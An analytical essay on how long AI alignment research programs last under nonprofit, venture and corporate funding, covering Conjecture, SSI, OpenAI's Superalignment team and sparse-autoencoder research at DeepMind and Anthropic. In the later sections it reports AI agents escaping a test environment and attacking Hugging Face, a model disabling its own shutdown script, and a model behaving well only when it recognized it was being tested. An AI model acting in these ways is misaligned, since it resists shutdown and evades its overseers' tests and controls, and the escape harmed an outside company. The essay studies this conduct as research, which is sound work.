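A company's start and end dates can be a poor guide to how long its research programs lasted. Conjecture existed for about four years, but its leaders dropped its first program, interpretability, in 2022, after less than a year. The company's lifespan is therefore not evidence that its investors were patient with interpretability.

The later years are harder to classify. In its roadmap for 2025 and beyond, Conjecture wrote about "cognitive software", including the danger of software that grows too complex and the need to trace where a system's reasoning comes from. Conjecture still aimed to build AI that people can understand, but its earlier proposal was about making an AI system think like a person, while the roadmap was about how people should write and maintain software. If this was a new method, cognitive emulation ended before the company did and lasted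 less than two years and nine months.

Ought's product, Elicit, is a clearer example. Elicit became a separate public benefit corporation in 2023, so its directors may weigh a stated social purpose against profit. It raised $9 million that year and another $22 million in early 2025, at a valuation of $100 million. For the later investors to make thirty times their money, the company would have to be worth about $3 billion, or more if it issued new shares. It can approach that value only by selling a lot of software to people who need to search and summarize scientific papers.

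These customers want some of what Ought was studying. Someone who reviews medical trials for a living has to see which passage in a paper supports each claim, so Elicit can profit from making its work easy to check. But they have no reason to pay for an experiment on whether people can supervise a system that is trying to deceive them. The name Elicit and some of the technique survived the change from nonprofit to company. The experiments on factored cognition had stopped about three years earlier, while Ought still relied on grants, so the investors did not end them, though they made Elicit less likely to restart them.

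Whether a program has survived depends on its aim and method. If a company keeps the name but changes what would count as success, the original program has ended, even if the same people still work there.

### Investors who don't stop

In a 2007 study, the management scholar Isin Guler found that venture firms became less likely to end an investment as they took part in more rounds, even when its prospects were declining. She combined interviews with venture capitalists and data on investments in US companies. Her findings cast doubt on the common assumption that venture investors end weak projects quickly because they risk their own returns and decide again at every round.

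Guler attributed much of this to pressures inside and outside the venture firm. A partner who recommended a company may lose standing with colleagues by admitting that it has failed. A firm that withdraws may also offend co-investors it would like to work with again. These people have more to lose with each round, though the latest round may not give them better information than before. These pressures can make investors reluctant to stop funding a company, which reduces the value of having the option to stop.

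Bergemann and Hege's model, by contrast, predicts that investors tend to stop too early. The two findings are compatible, because an investor may reject unfamiliar kinds of companies too quickly and still stay too long with those it has already funded. An alignment team could then have trouble raising its first or second round, as Conjecture did, but face little pressure from investors after its fifth.

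Guler studied ordinary companies, whose investors could at least look at sales. A partner can find it even easier to argue for one more round when a company's research produces no clear yearly results. Conjecture is a poor test of this because the critics knew of only one completed round, so perhaps no investor was yet committed enough to find it hard to stop funding it.

### Patience for famous founders

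SSI has had a very different experience with venture capital. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started it in June 2024 with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross, an earlier investor in Conjecture. They announced that the company's first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. This plan departs sharply from the usual sequence of prototype, customers and expansion.

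Within three months SSI had raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion. In April 2025 it raised about $2 billion more at a reported $32 billion. The first investors' stakes were then worth, on paper, roughly six times what they had paid seven months earlier, although SSI had no product and had published no research that could explain the increase. Between rounds, investors count anything that raises the next round's price as a result, and Sutskever's reputation and the general excitement about AI were apparently enough to raise it.

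The return calculation looks odd at this scale, because an investor who paid the April 2025 price would need SSI to be worth about $960 billion for a thirtyfold gain. The investors may have thought success was much more likely than 10%, or been content with a smaller multiple. They may also have expected to get their money back if the research failed, since a large company might buy SSI for its staff. Such a sale could have rewarded the investors while ending the program. In mid-2025 Gross left, and Sutskever took over as chief executive. Sutskever acknowledged rumors that other companies wanted to buy SSI, but said it meant to see its work through.

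Comparing SSI with Conjecture suggests that the size of the investment and the founders' standing affect persistence more than whether the money comes from investors. Conjecture's founders controlled their company's votes, but they soon needed more money from people who weren't convinced. SSI raised about 300 times as much. If it spent a hypothetical $500 million a year, $3 billion would last six years, and its leaders could continue for that long regardless of what outsiders thought of their progress. A large round therefore works much like a windfall, because it delays the next time the company has to ask for money and could be refused.

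Whether a program is funded by donations or investment still affects where it is likely to go. MIRI could spend its reserves on campaigning because no donor expected to be repaid. SSI's investors own shares that are valuable only if someone eventually pays for the company's technology or its staff, so a way to make AI safe that everyone could copy would make them little money. Sutskever also earned his reputation mainly by helping to make AI systems more capable. The investors' willingness to wait may be a reasonable bet that he can do so again, but it is much weaker evidence that he can make the resulting systems safe.

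## 2023 to 2026: alignment teams on corporate budgets

An alignment team inside a large AI company has a richer backer than most startups do but less control over its future, because the company can reassign its staff and computers at any time. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, although the team's main published experiment had produced encouraging results. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind cut back its main line of research in 2025 because the results were disappointing. Anthropic's researchers saw much of the same evidence and kept working with related methods.

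### Salaries and computing time

A corporate alignment team mainly needs salaries and computing time. Salaries are fairly stable, since moving or dismissing a researcher takes some effort. Computing time is less secure because the same chips could train the next product or serve customers. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI reassessed its computing budget every quarter. Researchers with a new project between budget meetings could request extra "flex" compute, but senior managers could refuse.

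Suppose an experiment needs 1,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models) for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. At a hypothetical rental price of $2 an hour, the experiment costs $1.44 million. But if a product team could earn a hypothetical $5 from each of those hours, running the experiment costs the company $3.6 million in lost income. In the stopping model from the first section, the threshold rises in proportion to the cost, so executives should require the probability that the program is sound to be two and a half times as high, even if the research has gone exactly as well as before. A nonprofit with money in the bank doesn't have this problem in the same form, because no product team is competing for its reserves.

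In return, a company can offer access that outsiders rarely get. The Superalignment team ran experiments on versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, and on the private data behind ChatGPT.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of solving, within four years, the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, led the Superalignment team.

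The usual way of training AI assistants depends on people rating their answers, which stops working when people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. The team's plan was to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work and align stronger systems. To trust this automated researcher, the team wanted to do three things first:

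- Train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, with other AI systems helping to evaluate its work. The team also had to learn how a model's behavior on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't.
- Validate it by automatically searching for bad behavior and for signs of trouble inside the network.
- Test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the team's methods caught them.

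OpenAI said a solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community. This standard is clearer than those most alignment programs have set themselves, though it still depends on experts agreeing.

OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how to calculate this, and gave examples of what it might mean. The percentages in the table are shares of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the last row assumes a total of 20%.

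| Possible meaning | Each of the first three years | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 20% |
| 20% in total, spread evenly | 5% | 5% |
| 20% in total, mostly at the end | 1–2% | 14–17% |

On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team 1% in the first year and still claimed to be on schedule. The promise also covered a fixed amount of compute, while the company kept acquiring chips. If OpenAI's total compute doubled every year, a yearly allocation of 5% of the 2023 amount would be about 0.6% of the total by the fourth year (5% ÷ 8). Unlike a team with a $5 million grant, which knows how much it has, this team would have had to negotiate for its share even if OpenAI had meant to keep its promise.

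### Weak supervisors and strong students

In December 2023 the team published an experiment on one part of the plan. Nobody can yet study people supervising a superhuman system, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the person with a small language model and the superhuman system with a larger one. They followed the same steps for each task:

1. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
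2. They trained the large model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

They then measured how much of the difference between the small model and the perfectly supervised one the student had made up:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

For example, if the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor's answers would recover none of it.

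A student model can outperform its teacher because it may already be able to do the task. A large model trained on a great deal of text can probably tell, at least roughly, whether a movie review is positive. The labels only have to show which task to do, so a few wrong ones may not matter. But the student could also learn to predict its teacher's mistakes, because training rewards it for matching the teacher's labels even when they are wrong.

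| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | Effect of the best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | About 25% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student; often above 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; up to 40% or more when the models were closer in size | Better results, especially for larger students |
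| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Some improvement, but still far from the ceiling |

Results on language questions improved when the researchers changed the training to reward the student for keeping its own confident answers, even when they contradicted the labels. For chess, the researchers used a chain of models in which each taught a slightly larger one. Neither method worked on every task. The chain helped only slightly with language questions and not at all with ChatGPT preferences.

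Students did sometimes learn their supervisors' mistakes. When the models were very different in size, the student often improved at first and then got worse as training continued. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap on ChatGPT preferences, but finding that moment required the correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman system would not have.

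Results were weakest on predicting human preferences, the task closest to real alignment work, since companies use such predictions to train their assistants. Burns and colleagues also noted two ways their setup might be too easy. Future systems will probably model human thinking well, so they may imitate human mistakes more easily than the student models imitated a small model's mistakes. The student models had also trained on plenty of text by people who could do the tasks, but no one has written down superhuman knowledge for future systems to learn from.

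The researchers described their methods as proofs of concept, which seems fair. They had shown that the problem could be studied through quick, cheap experiments with a clear measure of progress, which Agent Foundations never had. A funder who saw these results in early 2024 would have had good reason to pay for another year.

### Refused requests and the end of the team

OpenAI dissolved the team five months later. Sutskever and Leike resigned in the same week in May 2024, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was reassigning them. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team into its broader research.

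Leike had publicly complained that his team was "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggled for computing power. Six people familiar with the team all told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% and that managers routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, but other executives, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. OODA Loop summarized a similar account from a team member, who said OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised amount.

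Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman soon returned, and Sutskever stopped working at the company, although he did not formally leave until May 2024. The sources believed he had been the only member with enough influence to get the team more computing power. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

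All of these sources were anonymous, and people close to a disappointed team may exaggerate how badly the company treated it. They also had reason to fear speaking openly, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the equity of former employees who criticized it. Altman said the company had never done so and was changing the agreements. Leike complained under his own name, which makes the general account more credible.

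OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, publicly thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They wanted rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop", which Kahn took to mean more work on models under development and less on theories about future ones. This was the closest OpenAI's leaders came to publicly judging the program, and it was more about the company's priorities than about whether the research was succeeding.

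OpenAI later described the 20% as a commitment to safety work across the whole company and said it was still upholding that commitment. In its original announcement, OpenAI did say that many teams would contribute, but it described the safety of current products as separate, additional work. Counting that work would make the promise much easier to keep. OpenAI's replies did not include a figure for what the Superalignment team received, which would have settled most of the question.

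OpenAI's team did not last long enough to reach its stated aim, but neither its leaders nor the company concluded that its method had failed. Nobody had publicly judged the research unsuccessful before OpenAI stopped it, so the case can't be meaningfully compared with MIRI's persistence.

### What continued after Superalignment

At least five of the main experiment's twelve authors had left OpenAI by August 2024, including Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu. Fortune (2024) listed these three among a larger group of departing safety researchers. Leike joined Anthropic, where he started a team to work on similar problems.

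The team had released its code, and other researchers took up the idea. For example, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical study, put limits on how well a student can do. It concluded that the supervisor has to generalize well and estimate its own uncertainty realistically, and that too much training on weak labels makes the student worse. The second conclusion agrees with what the OpenAI team had seen. Outsiders can continue this research with any two models of different sizes, but few of them can use the largest models or a company's private training data.

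OpenAI also went on reorganizing its safety work:

- In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved that team's seven employees to other teams. The name is misleading here. OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote its mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, so its closure did not end a technical program.
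- In July 2026 the safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, noted that this was the second such merger in less than two years.
- In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it. As Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, explained, the two sides agreed that separate leaders now handled subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, but disagreed about whether a Preparedness team still existed.

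Alignment research can continue after an alignment team is merged with another research team. Researchers who report to a head of research may even find it easier to get computing time or to influence how the company trains its models. But it becomes harder to tell how much the company spends on alignment, and a manager responsible for both alignment and other research can move people between them without closing anything.

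Individual researchers can also lose their jobs while the work officially continues. In October 2026 OpenAI defended firing three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They had helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that the company cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied punishing them for raising concerns. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, the outside group investigating the incident, although talking to METR was his job. He suspected he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. There is not enough public information to determine who is right.

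These changes extended beyond safety. By late 2026 OpenAI was breaking up its separate robotics team, which it had rebuilt in 2024 after winding down an earlier effort in 2020. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that OpenAI had decided its general-purpose models could control robots without a separate organization. Altman was also urging employees to drop "side quests" as the company moved computing power between projects and prepared to go public. Alignment research is at a further disadvantage because its managers can seldom point to future sales.

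### How a sparse autoencoder works

Google DeepMind cut back its research on sparse autoencoders for more technical reasons. Sparse autoencoders, which Conjecture's researchers had worked on in 2022, are meant to translate a neural network's internal activity into features that people can understand. At each step, a language model represents the text so far as a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, called an activation. Researchers hope that each activation is the sum of a few meaningful patterns from a much larger set.

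Researchers first run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one layer. They then train two small networks together. The encoder turns each activation into a longer list of feature strengths, and the decoder uses those strengths to rebuild the activation. Leaving out some constants, they compute

features = max(0, E × activation)

reconstruction = D × features

where E and D are tables of numbers that training adjusts. In a common version, training tries to make this total as small as possible:

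squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the feature strengths

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second rewards using few features. A larger λ gives shorter descriptions but less accurate ones. (Some versions, including DeepMind's, penalize the number of active features instead of their total strength.)

An invented example shows why the second term matters. Suppose an activation has two numbers, but the model uses three patterns: (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for contracts and (−0.5, −0.87) for rain. The activation (2, 0) could be 2 units of cats, or it could be 3 units of cats, 1 of contracts and 1 of rain, because the extra parts cancel out. Both descriptions are exact, but the first has a total strength of 2 and the second a total of 5, so training pushes the autoencoder toward the first. The network can therefore use more patterns than an activation has numbers, and the autoencoder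 can still separate them if only a few are active at once.

Finally, a person or another language model reads the passages in which each feature is most active and writes a short description of what it means, such as "questions" or "legal language". Researchers can test the description by seeing how well it predicts the feature's activity in other passages.

Nobody has a list of a model's true features, if such a list exists, to compare with the features a sparse autoencoder finds. In 2024 many researchers instead tried to reduce the reconstruction error for a given number of active features. This measure could improve every month, but a lower error did not establish whether the features were good enough to catch a deceptive model.

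### A practical test at Google DeepMind

In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to study the basic science behind them. In 2025 the team reported the results of trying to put them to use. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if the method would eventually help with ambitious safety problems, it should already make some useful task easier.

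They chose to detect harmful requests, using detectors that read the activations of Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training. Some harmless prompts looked dangerous, such as those that quoted a harmful request but only asked how many words it contained. The researchers trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that weren't in the training examples.

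The competing method was a linear probe, one of the simplest available. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The researchers expected the probe to do well on familiar prompts but thought the autoencoder might win on unfamiliar ones, because a detector that used a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

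The result was the opposite. The table gives the probability that the probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (1.0 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing). It also shows how much performance dropped when a probe was given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation.

| | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the original activation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
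| Drop when using the reconstruction | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| The same, after training the autoencoder further on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A drop of 0.048 means the probe would misrank about one in 20 pairs of unfamiliar prompts, up from one in 1,000. The autoencoder had evidently lost some information the probe needed.

Detectors built directly from the features did worse than the linear probe. A single feature could not fit the training prompts. About 20 features together could, and they also handled new prompts of the same kind, but they were clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training on chats closed only about half of the gap.

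The autoencoder did help reveal a flaw in the data. One of its best features for separating the two kinds of prompts responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers corrected this before they trained their final detectors, so the linear probe, which outperformed the autoencoder, also benefited from the discovery. They thought they could have found the problem in other ways, given more time.

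The failure has several possible explanations. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would work poorly. The autoencoder may have missed some of the right features, or found the misleading ones just as easily. Smith and colleagues could not tell which explanation was correct, and only some of them would be evidence against the method in general.

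They therefore also drew on other groups' disappointing results on steering models and removing knowledge from them. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared autoencoder probes with simple alternatives on many datasets and found no consistent advantage. An informal account, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes how promising results kept disappearing once the researchers looked hard for a strong competing method. They had hoped the autoencoders would do better, which makes their negative result more believable. It was not entirely independent of DeepMind's, though, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

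DeepMind's team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders. It planned to keep using them as a tool but thought the field had probably invested too much in them. The team turned to comparing versions of a model, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before they answer.

### The team's new aims

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published in late 2025, set out a broader change. The team gave up on near-complete reverse-engineering of networks and wanted to work on problems that would matter directly for the safety of advanced AI. It wanted each project to have a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress toward the real goal.

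The team later thought it had made serious tactical mistakes in 2024 and had learned too little from reducing reconstruction error. It now tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working. Researchers can continue after that, but they have to decide to. If they still have no proxy task, the team recommends setting a new time limit and extending the work only once.

It also recommends trying the simplest method first. In one study, a model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when the researchers had asked it to allow this. They read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether to finish its mathematics problems or comply. When they stated clearly that shutdown came first, it always complied, and they never needed to look inside the network.

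Some readers objected that this would favor quick wins. One argued that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their discoveries would be useful, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to produce useful results within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from modest steps. The team accepted that undirected research might produce the largest breakthroughs and wanted part of the field to pursue it, but thought too many researchers were already doing so because they enjoyed it.

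*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes the related objection that if researchers compare every interpretability method with simpler methods that ignore a model's internals, the projects that survive will be those that improve a measured score, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. This is a danger for a company team, since managers can also see the scores. But a team without such tests can spend a year improving a number that means very little, as DeepMind's researchers believed they had.

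### Anthropic's different bet

Anthropic's 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity* did much to popularize sparse autoencoders, and the company did not follow DeepMind in turning away from this line of research. In 2025 its researchers published attribution graphs, which trace how features at one stage of a model influence features at later stages. The graphs use transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate what part of a network computes instead of rebuilding its activations. With these graphs, researchers can study the steps that lead to an answer as well as the concepts present at one moment.

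In an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a reason for the company's investment in interpretability. He expected very powerful AI soon and thought it unacceptable to deploy such systems without understanding them. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. On this view, disappointing results are a reason to improve the tools quickly, because there may be no good substitute for them.

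Anthropic's interpretability researchers also found practical uses for their work. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company noticed that the model's rate of misaligned behavior in its tests had fallen to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it recognized one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a pattern in the activations that represented this awareness. When they subtracted it and reran the tests, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%.

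This result strengthened the case for studying models' internals, but not particularly for using sparse autoencoders, which did no better here than a simpler way of finding the pattern. Nanda (2025) used the same example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for his own team's change of direction.

### Why the two teams disagreed

The choice of tasks explains part of the difference. Anthropic's researchers had also compared autoencoder probes with linear probes for detecting dangerous biology questions, and found a slight advantage for the autoencoders. Their method took each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, which helps if the evidence is spread over many words. In DeepMind's task, the model had already gathered most of the evidence at the end of the user's message, so the method helped little. Kantamneni and colleagues later found that a better kind of probe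 could often match this advantage.

The teams also used the tools for different purposes. DeepMind mainly tested whether an autoencoder could detect something its researchers had already defined, but researchers conducting an audit may not know what they are looking for. DeepMind's team agrees that autoencoders are good for such open-ended searches, and cites work in which autoencoders helped reveal a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. Once there is something specific to find, it recommends building a dataset and a probe. A team that does more open-ended audits could reasonably accept all of DeepMind's results and still want better autoencoders.

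Lindsey's team is also more wary of objective tasks. It prefers to explore a question with every available tool until it understands what is happening, and uses a measurable task mainly as a final check. DeepMind's team considers Lindsey's team unusually successful with this approach and thinks most researchers would do worse without stricter rules.

Switching methods probably costs Anthropic more. A company that has already trained transcoders for its models can reuse them cheaply, and its researchers know how to interpret the results. Some of these savings are a sound reason to continue. But people who have spent years on a method may also be slow to see that it isn't worth further investment, so a company's decision to continue could have either explanation.

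Leaders' convictions may matter even more than the cost of switching. Amodei and Christopher Olah both advised Open Philanthropy on its 2016 review of MIRI and later co-founded Anthropic. Olah had worked on interpretability for years. At DeepMind, Nanda had come to think that the most ambitious version of interpretability was probably dead, according to Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him. People who start with different expectations can disagree about a method even if they interpret each experiment the same way.

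Suppose that a truly important method would beat simple alternatives on 40% of tasks, and a merely interesting one on 10%. Four independent tests all fail. This happens with probability 0.6^4 = 0.13 for the important method and 0.9^4 = 0.66 for the other. A leader who began 50% confident that the method was important should now be

0.5 × 0.13 / (0.5 × 0.13 + 0.5 × 0.66) = 16%

confident. One who began at 80% should still be at about 44%. The first would probably move most of the team to other work, and the second might reasonably pay for another year. (The numbers are invented, and the actual tests shared some researchers and tools, so they provided less evidence than four independent ones.)

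Publication habits probably affected what outsiders know about the companies' decisions more than the decisions themselves. DeepMind's team had copied the idea of informal research updates from Anthropic, and used them for small and negative results that did not justify a paper. This let it explain its decision in detail. Anthropic had less to explain, since companies don't normally publish their reasons for continuing a program.

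### Quick endings, good and bad

The DeepMind case only partly supports the expectation that companies end weak research quickly because executives can act at any time and have other uses for the money. The team took about a year and a half after *Towards Monosemanticity* to reduce its investment, and its own researchers thought they could have learned the same lessons sooner. The public evidence also suggests that the team made the decision itself after testing the method, and there is no sign that an executive forced it to. The researchers could move to other interpretability work and stay together, which made it easier to admit that the old program was disappointing.

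Superalignment is better evidence that companies also end promising programs. Its best-known experiment had a clear measure of success, some good results and obvious next steps. The shortage of computing power and Sutskever's break with Altman seem to explain the program's end much better than any finding about weak-to-strong generalization. The program might have collapsed anywhere once both its leaders resigned. Still, a nonprofit with three more years of general support could have looked for new leaders, while OpenAI's researchers had no separate budget to keep the team together.

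Both cases are unusually visible because OpenAI had announced its team with a deadline and a budget, and DeepMind's researchers chose to publish their disappointment. One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thanked Nanda for writing it, adding, "Most people pivot quietly." A company can start a small alignment project, drop it after a month and never mention it. MIRI also kept most of its later research private, but it published its total spending and told its donors when its main program had failed. Companies rarely report what a single research team spent or whether its program failed.

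It is hard to say how quickly companies usually end alignment programs, because the programs that end fastest are the least likely to leave a public trace. The known cases may therefore make corporate programs look more persistent than they are. The unrecorded programs could include many weak ideas that managers were right to drop, along with good ones that lost the competition for chips. If OpenAI had never promised 20% of its computing power, its refusals of the Superalignment team's requests might have passed as ordinary budget decisions, and reporters would have had no figure to compare them with.
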